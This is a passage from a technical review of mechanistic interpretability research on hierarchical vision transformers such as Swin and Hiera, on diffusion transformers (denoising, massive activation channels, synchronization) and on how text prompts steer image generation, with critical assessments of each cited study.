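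The proposed circuit would have to distinguish real from pretended actions in new videos while the rest of the encoder receives activations from the opposite case. To explain how the encoder reaches its answer, researchers would also need to identify what information each connection carries, such as a hand's position or an object's movement.

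## What is known about the inner workings of Swin and other hierarchical models?

Few researchers have examined the components of hierarchical models such as Swin. Most published explanations are heatmaps, which show the parts of an image that affect the answer but not how the model computes it. In V-JEPA, the heads that attend over short distances matter most as a group, although any head could attend to the whole frame. In Swin's early stages, windows limit every head to short distances. Researchers therefore know something about these heads before running any experiment, but the windows also make several standard methods fail.

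### Windows, shifts and merges

The first stage of Swin represents a 224 × 224 image as a 56 × 56 grid of tokens. The first block divides this grid into 8 × 8 = 64 windows of 7 × 7 = 49 tokens, so each head computes 64 × 49² = 153,664 attention weights, compared with about 9.8 million if every token could attend to every other.

The second block moves the window borders by three tokens in each direction, so a new window can overlap four old ones. This leaves smaller windows along the edges and raises the total from 64 to 81. To save computation, Liu and colleagues roll the map three tokens up and to the left, so that tokens leaving at one edge re-enter at the opposite one. The map then divides into 64 full windows again, and a mask blocks attention between tokens that are together only because of the roll. Later blocks alternate between regular and shifted windows.

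In Swin-T, the first merge joins the four 96-number vectors from each two-by-two group of tokens into one vector of 384 numbers, which a learned matrix reduces to 192.

| Stage of Swin-T | Tokens | Windows | Width | Blocks | Heads per block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 × 56 | 64 | 96 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 28 × 28 | 16 | 192 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 14 × 14 | 4 | 384 | 6 | 12 |
| 4 | 7 × 7 | 1 | 768 | 2 | 24 |

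In the last stage, one window covers the whole map, so attention is global, as in a ViT.

The next table shows how far information can spread from each of two starting tokens. One is at the centre of a window near the middle of the image (row 25, column 25), and the other is in the top left corner. The percentages give the share of the map that the information can reach.

| After block | Map | From the middle | From the corner |
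|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 × 56 | 7 × 7 (1.6%) | 7 × 7 (1.6%) |
| 2 | 56 × 56 | 14 × 14 (6%) | 10 × 10 (3%) |
| 3 | 28 × 28 | 14 × 14 (25%) | 7 × 7 (6%) |
| 4 | 28 × 28 | 21 × 21 (56%) | 10 × 10 (13%) |
| 5 | 14 × 14 | everywhere | 7 × 7 (25%) |
| 6 | 14 × 14 | everywhere | 10 × 10 (51%) |
| 7 | 14 × 14 | everywhere | everywhere |

In a ViT, information from any token can reach every other token after one block. In Swin-T, information from opposite corners of the image can first meet in block 6, at tokens near the middle. The architecture sets these limits, and a trained model may move information more slowly.

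Swin also handles position differently. It adds no position vectors to its tokens. Each head instead has a learned bias $B$ that depends only on the displacement between two tokens in a window:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}} + B\right)V .$$

Displacements run from −6 to +6 along each axis, so a head has 13 × 13 = 169 bias values. A researcher can read these from the weights without running the model. If the bias outweighs the query-key term, the head mixes neighbouring tokens in nearly the same way for every image, like the fixed kernels that Yang and colleagues substituted for heads in V-JEPA. The bias values alone do not show whether this happens, because the size of the query-key term depends on the image.

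### What this does to standard methods

Swin has no class token. It predicts the label from the average of the last stage's 49 tokens, so no single token carries all the information used for the prediction. Each attention map shows only how tokens attend to others in the same window. Tracing information from the image to the label therefore requires combining the maps of many blocks, reversing the cyclic shift in every second block and accounting for three patch-merging steps.

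The merges also change what a direction in activation space means. If $x_1, \dots, x_4$ are the four tokens in a group, then, leaving normalization aside, the merged token is

$$y = \sum_{k=1}^{4} W_k\, x_k ,$$

where $W_1$ to $W_4$ are four blocks of the learned matrix. Suppose a direction $d$ stands for "vertical edge" in the first stage. In the second stage it becomes $W_1 d$, $W_2 d$, $W_3 d$ or $W_4 d$, depending on which corner of the group the edge was in. Since the merge halves the count of numbers, it also loses some combinations entirely. A probe or SAE trained in one stage therefore cannot be applied directly to the next.

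Direct attribution can still work, because most of the merge is linear. The standard code first normalizes the combined vector $x$ of the four tokens by subtracting its mean $\mu$ and dividing by its standard deviation $\sigma$. If $x$ is a sum of $n$ contributions $c_i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ keep their values from the actual run, then

$$W\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} W\,\frac{c_i - \mu/n}{\sigma} ,$$

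leaving out the normalization's learned scale and offset. Each term on the right is one contribution carried through the merge, and the terms add up exactly to the real output. They do not predict what would happen if a contribution disappeared. If removing a head lowered $\sigma$ from 2 to 1, everything else would double in size, and the frozen calculation would miss this.

### Decomposing Swin and MaxViT

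Balasubramanian and colleagues used this idea to split the final representation of several vision transformers into contributions from heads and MLPs. Their algorithm, RepDecompose, works backwards through the operations that produced the representation. It follows both inputs of an addition, applies other linear operations, such as a merge, to each contribution separately, and splits sums over heads or tokens into their terms. It stops when it reaches a non-linear operation. The same code can therefore handle shifted windows, merges and the averaging of final tokens without a new derivation for each model.

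They applied it to Swin-B, which has 24 blocks, and kept the last six blocks separate. This gives 128 heads and 6 MLPs, plus one term for everything earlier. Half of these heads come before the last merge. They also studied MaxViT, which combines convolutions with attention inside local blocks and across a sparse grid, but did not split up its convolutions. For both models they counted only direct contributions.

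Swin has no text encoder to describe these contributions, so a second algorithm, CompAlign, translates them into CLIP's space. It trains a linear map $f_i$ for each component by minimizing, on average over images,

$$1 - \cos\Big(\sum_i f_i(c_i),\; z_{\mathrm{CLIP}}\Big) + \lambda \sum_i \lVert f_i^{\top} f_i - I \rVert_F ,$$

where $z_{\mathrm{CLIP}}$ is CLIP's representation of the same image. The first part makes the translated contributions add up to CLIP's answer. The second keeps each map close to a rotation. Without it, a map could enlarge a minor property of a component, such as texture, until it seemed to be the component's main role. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that only rotations, possibly with one common change of scale, always preserve which of two vectors is longer, both within a component and between components.

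The resulting descriptions are rough. Balasubramanian and colleagues checked them on DeiT, a plain ViT trained on ImageNet, whose output layer can also describe each component with ten class names. On average, 18.5% of the names from CompAlign exactly matched those from the output layer, compared with 8% when all components shared one unrestricted map. They did not report this check for Swin.

They then removed layers one at a time, starting from the last, by replacing each layer's contribution with its average. In CLIP and DINOv2, ImageNet accuracy soon fell to zero. In Swin, MaxViT, DeiT and DINO, all trained on ImageNet, it fell gradually and reached zero only after more than half of the layers were gone. Removing MaxViT's last four layers barely reduced its accuracy. Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that models trained on ImageNet store useful information redundantly across layers.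 Because no intact layer follows a removed one, the experiment amounts to reading the answer from an earlier point in the network. It shows that much of the answer is present well before the last layer, and that training data seem to matter more here than hierarchy. It does not show how removing an early or middle layer while leaving later layers intact would affect Swin.

In Swin and MaxViT, groups of components represented properties such as colour, shape and location well, but single components did not respond strongly to any one property. To find images that resembled a reference image in one respect, Balasubramanian and colleagues needed about nine components in Swin and MaxViT, compared with about three in the other models. Part of the difference may be that Swin-B has more heads and each is smaller, with 32 dimensions compared with 64 in DeiT, so it may take more of them to do the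 same work.

The most direct test of these groups used pictures of water birds and land birds pasted onto water or land backgrounds. Balasubramanian and colleagues ablated the ten components most specific to location, which raised Swin's accuracy from 83.4% to 87.1% on water birds over land and from 89.3% to 92.3% on land birds over water. Accuracy did not change when the bird and background matched. This is good evidence that the chosen components carry information about the background and that Swin uses it, although a comparison with ten random components would make it stronger.

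### Swin V2, Hiera and SAM 2

Later work applied attribution to Aurora, a weather model built around a three-dimensional version of Swin V2, Swin's successor. In *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?*, Kasteleyn and Lucic (2026) traced relevance from the model's internal representation of Europe back to the input, using a small version of Aurora and a storm from 1987. Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation, divides a value among the inputs that produced it, one layer at a time. They adapted the attention layers so that they could trace relevance through the cyclic roll. Masking the most relevant 1% of input pixels changed the pressure forecast for Europe 3.31 times as much as masking random pixels.

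However, the random pixels came from the whole North Atlantic sector, and Europe makes up only about 38% of it. Choosing random pixels within Europe would put 2.6 times as many masked pixels in the forecast region. Much of the measured effect could therefore come from marking the right region rather than the storm itself. Kasteleyn and Lucic also examined the main directions of variation in the middle of the network. The largest separated winter from summer, while stormy and calm days overlapped. There were only 17 stormy days, so this is weak evidence about whether Aurora has a feature for storms.

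Hiera is a hierarchical transformer made of ordinary ViT blocks. It uses windows in its first two stages and global attention in the last two, and it adds a learned position vector to each token. *Window Attention is Bugged* (2023) found that these vectors repeat every 8 by 8 tokens, exactly matching the layout of the windows. All windows share the same attention weights, so training pushes them towards the same operation and similar position vectors. The repetition was much clearer in models trained to fill in hidden parts of images, where most windows are missing at each step and any given neighbour of a window may be absent.

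This explanation implies that the usual way of adapting a model to larger images is faulty. Engineers stretch the grid of position vectors to fit the image, which moves the repeating pattern out of line with the windows. When the researchers trained Hiera further on images of 256 pixels instead of 224, its accuracy fell from 85.6% to 85.2%, although larger images normally help. They then built the position vectors from two parts, a pattern that repeats in every window and a coarse map that stretches with the image. With these vectors, the same increase in image size raised accuracy from 85.7% to 86.0%. Of the published results on hierarchical models, this comes closest to explaining a mechanism, since it starts from the weights, gives a cause and corrects a fault, but it concerns only the position vectors. The researchers also suggest that attention within windows resembles a convolution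 with gaps, but they infer this from the similarity between position vectors of tokens at regular distances, not from what the heads do.

Hiera is also the image encoder of SAM 2, Meta's model for outlining and tracking objects in video. In *How Universal Are SAM2 Features?*, Khairi Atani, Harell and colleagues (2025) studied how training for this task changes the encoder. They froze the original Hiera and SAM 2's version, then trained a small transformer, called the neck, to pass each encoder's output to existing models for other tasks. SAM 2's encoder was better at estimating depth, with an error of 3.07 compared with Hiera's 3.21. Hiera was better at captioning and at locating human joints, where it scored 73.3 compared with 69.8. Khairi Atani and colleagues conclude that specialization discards information. But SAM 2's encoder scored 66.9 on joints with a four-layer neck and 69.8 with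 a six-layer one, so some of the information that seemed lost was still present but harder to extract.

Attempts to make SAM 2 faster provide evidence about which of its computations matter. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) observed in *Efficient-SAM2* that the encoder attends broadly over the frame, whereas the part that draws the outline attends mostly to the object. They sent windows that probably contained only background through a shortcut of two small linear layers and also trimmed the model's memory of earlier frames. Together, these changes made a large SAM 2 model 1.68 times as fast and reduced its accuracy on one test set by 1.0%. Most of the encoder's work on background windows is therefore unnecessary for tracking a known object. The experiment resembles an ablation, but the researchers trained the shortcut to imitate the full model, so it may reproduce the background information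 that later parts use.

A coarser study, *An Analysis of Data Transformation Effects on Segment Anything 2* (2025), examined the model at five points as it processed altered videos, to find which stage distinguishes the target from objects that obscure it. The study looked only at whole modules, so it cannot identify heads or features in the encoder.

### Heatmaps

Heatmap methods for ViTs often combine attention maps across layers. One well-known method, by Chefer and colleagues, weights each attention map by how strongly it affects the predicted class. Nguyen, Lee and Kim (2023) found in *Inspecting Explainability of Transformer Models with Additional Statistical Information* that this method's heatmaps for Swin initially marked the four corners of the image, regardless of where the object was. The entries of the corner tokens have an unusually high standard deviation. Normalization divides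 each token by its standard deviation, which reduces the corner tokens' influence, but the heatmap method ignored this step.

Nguyen and colleagues added the missing division and handled merges by averaging the rows of the four merged tokens. The overlap between heatmap and object rose from 39% to 49%, and to 54% when they included one more layer. The same kind of heatmap reached 63% on a ViT. Their maps use only the last two layers, so they do not trace information back through Swin's earliest stages. They also do not explain why the corner tokens vary so much.

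Decomposition also yields heatmaps, as it did for CLIP. For Swin, the heatmaps of Balasubramanian and colleagues correctly classified 71% of pixels as object or background, compared with 60% for Grad-CAM, an older method that weights the final feature map by its effect on the class score. Matching an object's outline tests a heatmap only indirectly, because a model may also rely on the background, as Swin did with the birds.

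Another approach changes the model so that its heatmaps look better. Tran, Lahiani and colleagues (2024), in *B-Cos Aligned Transformers Learn Human-Interpretable Features*, replaced the linear operations in Swin with B-cos operations:

$$\lVert x \rVert\; |\cos(x, w)|^{B}\; \mathrm{sgn}(\cos(x, w)).$$

The output is large only if the input $x$ points in nearly the same direction as the weight vector $w$, so training pushes the weights to resemble patterns in the data. The F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, rose from 89.1 to 91.5 on one set of medical images and from 48.2 to 53.0 on another. Pathologists also found the new model's attention maps more plausible than Swin's. But Tran and colleagues saw no obvious way to display windowed attention, so for these maps they replaced the last block of both models with a global one. The maps therefore come from a block that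 Swin does not have, and a map can look plausible to an expert even if the model did not use what it marks.

Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, used Swin to test whether a heatmap's quality depends on the type of model or on how the model reads out its answer. Swin is a transformer, but it averages a final spatial map, as a convolutional network does. The researchers trained four classifiers to recognize defects on silicon wafers, then blanked out pixels in the order given by each heatmap. The deletion score is the average remaining confidence, so lower is better.

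| Model and its usual heatmap method | Deletion, pixels set to zero | Deletion, pixels blurred |
|---|---|---|
| ViT, attention rollout | 0.221 | 0.693 |
| Swin, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.700 |
| ResNet with attention, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.681 |

With pixels set to zero, Swin scored closer to the two convolutional networks than to the ViT, which Jia and colleagues take as support for the readout explanation. But they also used different heatmap methods for the ViT and Swin. On wafer images of 64 by 64 pixels, Swin's last map has only 2 by 2 tokens, so Grad-CAM could do little more than pick out a quarter of the image. When they used the same method for all four models, masking random areas and recording the effect on the answer, the scores fell to between 0.09 and 0.13. The differences in the table therefore come mostly from the heatmap methods. Even the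 models' ranking changed when pixels were blurred instead of set to zero. These results don't show that Swin's computation is easier or harder to understand than a ViT's.

Jia and colleagues did not use attention rollout on Swin because Swin has no class token and, in their view, its windows define no global path between tokens. The second reason is overstated, since paths through successive windows connect the whole image. Nguyen and colleagues multiplied attention maps along part of these paths.

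### Is Swin's attention the most interpretable?

Singh (2026), in *Not All Attention Is Equal*, rated the interpretability of 21 attention methods and related designs on a scale from 1 to 10. Swin received 8, the highest score, and the original transformer received 6. Singh's reason is that attention within small regions gives the model a spatial structure people can interpret. Singh cites only the original Swin paper for this, which concerns accuracy and speed.

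Under Singh's rubric, a score of 8 requires an established theory and components with identifiable roles. Balasubramanian and colleagues found nearly the opposite for Swin: individual components were weak, and properties were spread over groups of them. The score is also meant to reflect the available tools, and Swin has fewer than plain transformers. Singh assigned all the scores alone and warns against reading much into small differences. A score one point lower would put Swin level with four other methods. Locality is an advantage, but it only limits which positions a head can read from.

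### The missing experiments

Searches up to December 2026 found no published study that applies activation patching, SAEs or transcoders to Swin, Swin V2, Hiera or SAM 2's encoder, or identifies a circuit in any of them. They also found no component-level study of Video Swin, whose attention windows span several frames.

As a result, nobody has shown whether heads in shifted windows have different roles from heads in regular windows, or which features patch merging keeps or loses. It is also unknown whether Swin joins the parts of an object gradually, as its windows suggest, or mostly in the later stages, where attention reaches the whole image. Activation patching could test this with pairs of images that differ in one small region. In Swin-T, a change in one corner cannot affect the opposite corner before block 7, so researchers could rule out many connections before searching for the circuit.

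## How do attention and MLPs divide the work of denoising?

A diffusion transformer outputs a prediction for every patch, not a class label. Judging what its components contribute first requires knowing what a perfect prediction would be.

### The ideal denoiser

Let $x$ be a clean image and $y = x + \sigma\varepsilon$ the same image with random noise of strength $\sigma$. A network that predicts the noise also predicts the clean image, because subtracting the noise from $y$ leaves $x$. Training penalizes squared error, and the prediction for patch $m$ with the lowest average squared error is its expected value given the noisy image:

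$$D^*_m(y) = \mathbb{E}[\,x_m \mid y\,].$$

If a noisy image could equally well show a black cat or a white one, the ideal prediction is a grey cat. As the noise falls, fewer clean images are consistent with the noisy one, so the prediction sharpens.

This ideal causes a problem when the training set is finite. If the training images $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(n)}$ are the only possible ones, the expected value is a weighted average of them:

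$$\hat D_m(y) = \sum_{i} w_i\, x^{(i)}_m , \qquad w_i \propto \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert y_B - x^{(i)}_B\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big),$$

where $B$ is the part of the image used for the comparison. If $B$ is the whole image, the nearest training image receives almost all the weight at low noise, so a perfect denoiser would only reproduce its training set. Real diffusion models generate new images. One explanation is that they denoise locally, using a smaller context $B$ for each patch. The sky can then follow one training image and the ground another.

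Earlier versions of this explanation choose the context by a fixed rule, such as a square around the patch, and look up matching patches in the training set. A DiT cannot access its training images during generation. *How Do DiTs Denoise?* (October 2026) examines which parts of a DiT do the equivalent work.

### One block of a DiT

A DiT block is a ViT block with six extra vectors. If $h_i$ is the residual stream at token $i$, the block computes

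$$u_i = (1+\gamma)\odot \mathrm{LN}(h_i) + \beta, \qquad s_i = h_i + \alpha \odot \mathrm{Attn}_i(u),$$

$$v_i = (1+\tilde\gamma)\odot \mathrm{LN}(s_i) + \tilde\beta, \qquad h_i' = s_i + \tilde\alpha \odot \mathrm{MLP}(v_i).$$

LN is layer normalization and $\odot$ is entrywise multiplication. AdaLN computes the scales $\gamma, \tilde\gamma$, the shifts $\beta, \tilde\beta$ and the gates $\alpha, \tilde\alpha$ from the noise level and the other conditions. The scales and shifts change the inputs to attention and the MLP, and the gates set how much of each one's output enters the residual stream. Training starts with the gates at zero, so at first each block passes its input on unchanged.

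Each of the six vectors has one entry per channel (a coordinate of the residual stream). DiT-XL/2, the largest DiT, has 1,152 channels, so AdaLN sets 6,912 numbers in each block. These numbers are the same for every token, so AdaLN can strengthen or weaken a channel at a given noise level, but it cannot adjust sky tokens differently from ground tokens.

### Gathering context, then predicting

*How Do DiTs Denoise?* splits local denoising into two operations:

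$$\mathbb{E}[\,x_m \mid y_B\,] = f_m\big(S_m(y)\big).$$

The aggregator $S_m$ selects and summarizes the relevant patches, and the predictor $f_m$ estimates the clean patch from the summary.

Suppose every image has three patches, which are either all white (+1) or all black (−1) with equal probability, and that after adding noise with $\sigma = 1$, the patches of one image have the values −0.2, 0.9 and 0.8. From its own value alone, the first patch is slightly more likely to be black, and its expected value is tanh(−0.2) ≈ −0.20. But the three values add up to 1.5, which gives tanh(1.5) ≈ 0.91, so the patch is almost certainly white. Here the aggregator is the sum and the predictor is tanh. An attention head could average the three patches, and an MLP could turn the average into the prediction. If the image also had an unrelated fourth patch, the head's QK part would have to give it no weight.

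On this view, attention is a DiT's aggregator and the MLP its predictor. One can write the MLP, apart from a constant, as

$$\mathrm{MLP}(v) = \sum_r \mathrm{gelu}(k_r \cdot v + b_r)\, w_r ,$$

where each hidden unit compares the token with a learned key $k_r$ and adds the learned vector $w_r$ in proportion to the match. (GELU is a function that suppresses most negative inputs.) This resembles the lookup in the training set, with learned entries in place of training patches.

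The algebra covers a single layer without residual connections. In a full network, later attention layers take the outputs of earlier MLPs as input, so the two roles could mix. Part of the division holds in any transformer by design, but experiments are needed to test whether the rest holds in trained DiTs.

### Which patches a prediction needs

One set of experiments tested JiT, a diffusion transformer that works on pixels and cuts an image into 256 patches, on noisy ImageNet photographs. Every layer could use only the patches nearest to the target. At $\sigma = 1$, the large version had an error of 0.0161 with 32 patches and 0.0151 with the whole image. At $\sigma = 4$, the errors were 0.0532 and 0.0436. Most of the useful context is therefore nearby, but the model needs more context when there is more noise.

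They then compared ways of choosing the patches from which a frozen model had to denoise the target. One method ranked patches by their attention weights for each noisy image, averaged over all heads and layers. The others used fixed rankings, based on distance, average attention over many images, the output's sensitivity to each patch, or the covariance of pixels in the training data.

At low noise ($\sigma \approx 0.11$ on ImageNet), attention for the current image worked best, with a clear advantage at 32 patches. Average attention did worse, so the best context depends on what the image shows. At high noise ($\sigma = 9$), simple distance matched or beat attention, especially on ImageNet, presumably because an image that is nearly all noise contains little information for attention to use.

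Patches selected by the attention of the base version of JiT (131 million weights) were also useful to the large version (459 million). This suggests that the selection reflects properties of the images and not only one network's internal code. One weakness is that the attention ranking is computed from the whole noisy image, so the choice of patches can itself carry information about the excluded ones.

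### One memory for all layers

If the MLPs act as a memory of keys and values, different layers might be able to share one. The researchers trained 12-layer DiTs in which every layer used its own projections to read from a common bank of 2,304 entries. They compared these with ordinary DiTs of the same size, about 134 million weights, using FID, which measures the distance between the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better). Sharing the memory improved FID from 14.51 to 11.13 on faces, from 64.75 to 56.93 on ImageNet at 128 pixels, and from 78.34 to 75.50 at 256 pixels.

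Each figure comes from a single training run per model, and the ordinary model for ImageNet at 128 pixels needed a lower learning rate to recover from numerical problems. The result shows that a DiT can work well with a shared memory, but not that the MLPs of existing DiTs store the same entries in every layer. In smaller models, the researchers also tried a predictor closer to the original theory, with separate learned patches for each position and softmax weights. It did worse than the best versions that shared entries across positions, so the analogy with looking up training patches is only partial.

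### Moving weights between face models

The third experiment used three models trained on photographs of faces: a U-ViT (a transformer with extra skip connections) at 64 pixels, a DiT at 128, and a latent flow model at 256. The researchers trained each further on artistic portraits, animal faces and another set of face photographs, adjusting the QK, OV and MLP weights together. They then copied some of the new weights into the original model. By using the same starting noise, they could compare the resulting picture with those from the original and retrained models.

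Images generated with only the new QK weights stayed closer to the original model's in all nine combinations of model and dataset, while those generated with the new OV and MLP weights were closer to the retrained model's. This fits the idea that related image datasets need similar rules for where to attend, but different content.

However, training had also changed the OV and MLP weights 1.55 to 2.22 times as much as the QK weights in total. When the researchers scaled the changes to equal size, the pictures with new OV and MLP weights were closer to the retrained model's in only two of the nine cases. They still resembled its pictures more than the QK pictures did in all nine, so the direction of the change matters as well as its size.

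A separate test avoids mixing weights from two models. The researchers trained each face model on 1,057 artistic portraits from the MetFaces collection, updating only certain weights and keeping the number of trainable values equal. The table gives the resulting FID.

| Weights trained | U-ViT, 64 pixels | DiT, 128 pixels | Latent flow model, 256 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| QK | 58.7 | 82.0 | 80.2 |
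| OV | 54.9 | 74.7 | 76.8 |
| MLP | 54.5 | 73.6 | 75.5 |
| OV and MLP | 54.4 | 74.0 | 75.2 |
| All three | 54.5 | 73.9 | 75.4 |

Training only QK gave clearly the worst results, while training only OV or only the MLPs worked about equally well. Because OV is part of attention, this evidence supports a division between selecting which positions to attend to and processing their content more than a division between attention and MLPs. The researchers acknowledge that none of their experiments shows that attention and MLPs carry out the two operations layer by layer.

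### A few very large channels

Some channels in a DiT have far larger values than the rest. Gan, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing Diffusion Transformers for Visual Correspondence by Modulating Massive Activations*, call an activation massive if it is about 100 times the median size. They found massive activations in channel 676 of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and in channels 154 and 1446 of FLUX. These channels had massive activations at every image token, whatever the image. In language models, by contrast, massive activations occur mainly at special tokens, such as the first.

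These channels coincide with the largest entries of the AdaLN gate on the MLP's output. A large gate entry amplifies the MLP's output in that channel, which would explain the pattern, although Gan and colleagues did not change the gate to test this. The next AdaLN step then shrinks the massive values before they reach attention or the MLP. In the raw residual stream, the massive channels make all tokens point in nearly the same direction, which makes it harder to use a DiT to find matching points in two photographs. Taking the features after AdaLN largely removes this problem.

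The same study concludes that massive channels contain little local information, because their values vary little between patches relative to their average. This is convincing for Stable Diffusion 3.5, where the massive channel averages −44.51 and its reported variation is 0.50, less than the tenth-largest channel's 2.36. In FLUX, the two massive channels vary by 3.99 and 8.50, more than the tenth-largest channel's 3.16, so they could carry a good deal of local information on top of a large constant.

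### Detail or content?

In *Massive Activations Are the Key to Local Detail Synthesis in Diffusion Transformers*, Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested what the massive channels do by setting them to zero in one layer of a model and letting the remaining layers run as usual. The pictures kept their subject and layout but lost textures and small parts such as eyes and hair. In automatic comparisons with the originals, the altered pictures won 46.2% and 51.2% of the time on two measures of how well they matched the prompt, but only 2.8% and 7.8% of the time on two measures that the researchers used for detail.

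The massive values also grew steadily as the noise fell, but varied little across 1,000 prompts. Gan and colleagues infer that the noise level controls these channels and that they drive the synthesis of detail, which diffusion models add late in denoising.

The experiment has two weaknesses. The metrics used to measure detail actually predict which pictures people prefer or find attractive, so the claim about detail rests largely on looking at examples. Also, setting a massive value to zero both removes its information and lowers the token's standard deviation, so layer normalization enlarges the values in every other channel. Replacing the massive value with its average would be a cleaner test. Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) later reported in *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* that disrupting the same number of random ordinary channels has almost no visible effect. But those channels hold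 much smaller values, so disrupting them is a much smaller change.

The researchers turned the finding into a method called Detail Guidance. In each denoising step, the model makes its normal prediction $D$ and a second prediction $D_{\text{zero}}$ with the massive channels suppressed, and the program uses

$$D + w\,(D - D_{\text{zero}})$$

to push the image away from the version that lacks detail. In the 2026 version, this raised an aesthetic score for Stable Diffusion 3.5 from 5.94 to 6.16. It also raised a score for matching the prompt from 70.09 to 83.66, which one would not expect if the channels affected detail alone.

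Turri, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture*, argue that the channels also carry content. When they set the channels with the largest averages to zero in all layers and denoising steps of five models, image quality and the match with the prompt fell sharply. The large channels also outline the subject. The researchers used only 12 of them to divide the tokens of FLUX.2-klein into two groups, and the overlap with a separate program's division into subject and background reached about 0.5, where 1 is perfect. With the 12 smallest channels, the overlap stayed near 0.2.

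In their most direct test, Turri and colleagues used activation patching. They generated two images from the same noise with different prompts and copied large channels from one run, the source, into the other. Copying them at all image tokens in the middle layers nearly reproduced the source image, while copying them only at the tokens of the source's subject combined content from both prompts. The copied channels are therefore enough to transfer content. However, the best setting for most models copied 1,024 channels, about a third of those in FLUX.1, and only two FLUX channels had met the earlier definition of massive, so the experiment shows little about those two channels on their own.

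### When a DiT commits to one image

From pure noise, a DiT can arrive at many different pictures. Albrychiewicz, Franco Valiente and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting the Synchronization Gap*, studied when and where it settles on one. Their method runs two copies, A and B, from slightly different noise and lets them read from each other. The attention output for copy A becomes

$$\frac{1}{1+g}\big(A_{AA}V_A + g\,A_{AB}V_B\big),$$

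where $A_{AA}$ and $A_{AB}$ are the attention weights of A's tokens on A and on B, and $V_A$ and $V_B$ are the values they read. The copies are independent at $g = 0$ and give each other equal weight at $g = 1$.

The theory follows small differences between the copies through a block. One part of the difference arises because the same attention pattern carries different content, and it shrinks by a factor of $(1-g)/(1+g)$. The other arises because the attention patterns differ, and it shrinks only by $1/(1+g)$. To describe commitment, the researchers assume that each kind of difference has two possible outcomes, which leads to the equation

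$$u = \kappa \tanh(u).$$

If $\kappa$ is at most 1, the only solution is $u = 0$, and the copies have not separated. If $\kappa$ is above 1, there are two more solutions, which are about ±1.29 for $\kappa = 1.5$. A difference commits when its $\kappa$ passes 1. The synchronization gap is the delay between when coarse differences, such as layout, commit and when fine ones, such as texture, do.

The theory predicts that coarse differences commit first and that the gap closes as $g$ approaches 1. This order depends on the assumption that attention passes on coarse differences more strongly than fine ones, which the researchers did not derive from the network's weights.

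For the measurements, they used DiT-XL/2 with 100 denoising steps, mostly on one ImageNet class. They coupled 32 pairs of copies for part of the run, then let each copy continue alone and compared the finished images. The estimated time of commitment fell from step 63.6 (95% interval 50.0 to 96.6) at $g = 0.1$ to step 44.2 (35.6 to 58.8) at $g = 1$, but the intervals overlap, so the trend is uncertain. It is much clearer that, at medium and strong coupling, coarse structure settled about 40 steps before fine detail. That gap did not close as $g$ approached 1, although the theory predicted it would.

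Albrychiewicz and colleagues found better agreement inside the network. They sorted the differences between the copies' activations by their size at the start of generation. Without coupling, the larger and smaller differences behaved alike through most of the network, apart from erratic behavior around blocks 16 to 22, and separated clearly only in about the last five of the 28 blocks. At $g = 0.3$ the separation had almost disappeared, though the theory's factor $(1-g)/(1+g)$ is still 0.54. These internal differences are not the same as coarse and fine structure in the picture, so the result does not show that the last blocks determine which layout or texture appears.

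### How well the accounts agree

All three lines of work link the computation to the noise level, and their timings are roughly compatible. Coarse structure settles early. Later, when the noise is low, the choice of context depends more on the image and the massive channels reach their largest values. But no experiment links these changes to each other. The context tests used real photographs with added noise, the massive channels come mostly from text-to-image models, and the commitment times come from a DiT that receives only a class label.

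Timing may also explain part of the dispute over massive channels. Gan and colleagues' 2026 method leaves these channels almost intact in the early steps when it builds the prediction without detail, so that the image's overall structure can form. This suggests that the channels matter for content early and for detail late. Turri and colleagues disrupted them in every step, which would damage both. Zeroing the same few channels only before or only after the image's layout is set would test this directly.

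It is also unclear how these channels fit into the division between gathering and predicting. Their link with the gate on the MLP's output suggests that MLPs write them, but attention adds to them too. Researchers could split the value in channel 676 into contributions from each attention layer and MLP, as they can with a logit, to see which ones produce it at each noise level.

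## How does a text prompt reach the right part of the image?

A prompt such as "red square above and to the left of blue circle" has to affect each part of the image differently. Some models feed a summary of the prompt into AdaLN, but AdaLN rescales every image token in the same way. A diffusion transformer relies mainly on attention between image tokens and individual text tokens to put the square and the circle in different places.

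### Cross-attention and joint attention

Each block in the PixArt family of image generators has a separate cross-attention layer, where image tokens supply the queries and text tokens supply the keys and values. The text vectors stay the same in every block and every denoising step, so if a head attends to "above", we know which vector it reads. In an MM-DiT, text tokens also have queries and read from the image, so after ten blocks the token that started as "above" may hold something quite different.

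*Padding Tone* (2025) showed that padding, the meaningless tokens that bring every prompt to the same length, affects the picture in some diffusion models. In Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL, two older models with cross-attention, it had almost no influence. In Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, the text encoder also put no useful information into the padding, but inside the diffusion model, the padding picked up information that affected the picture. The researchers found this by replacing tokens there before every attention block.

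### A circuit for "above and to the left of"

In *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) trained small PixArt-style models from scratch on 10,000 simple images. Each image shows two different shapes, one red and one blue, on a grey background, and its caption states their spatial relation. The largest model has 12 layers with 12 heads each and works on an 8 × 8 grid of image tokens.

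In the simplest version, each text token is a fixed random vector plus a code for its position in the caption, so the token for "above" contains no information about the other words. Without the position code, "red square above blue circle" and "blue circle above red square" give the model the same set of vectors. The model's accuracy on spatial relations was 21% without the code and 84% with it.

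The model produces far too many attention maps to inspect by eye. With 96 prompts, 49 images per prompt, 14 denoising steps and 144 heads, there are about 9.5 million. The sampler also runs the model without the prompt at every step, which doubles the number. To search them, Wang and colleagues used a program that finds the image tokens each object covers, and sorted the text tokens by role, such as relation words and shape words. For each head and step they computed

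$$s = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\, M_i\, T_j ,$$

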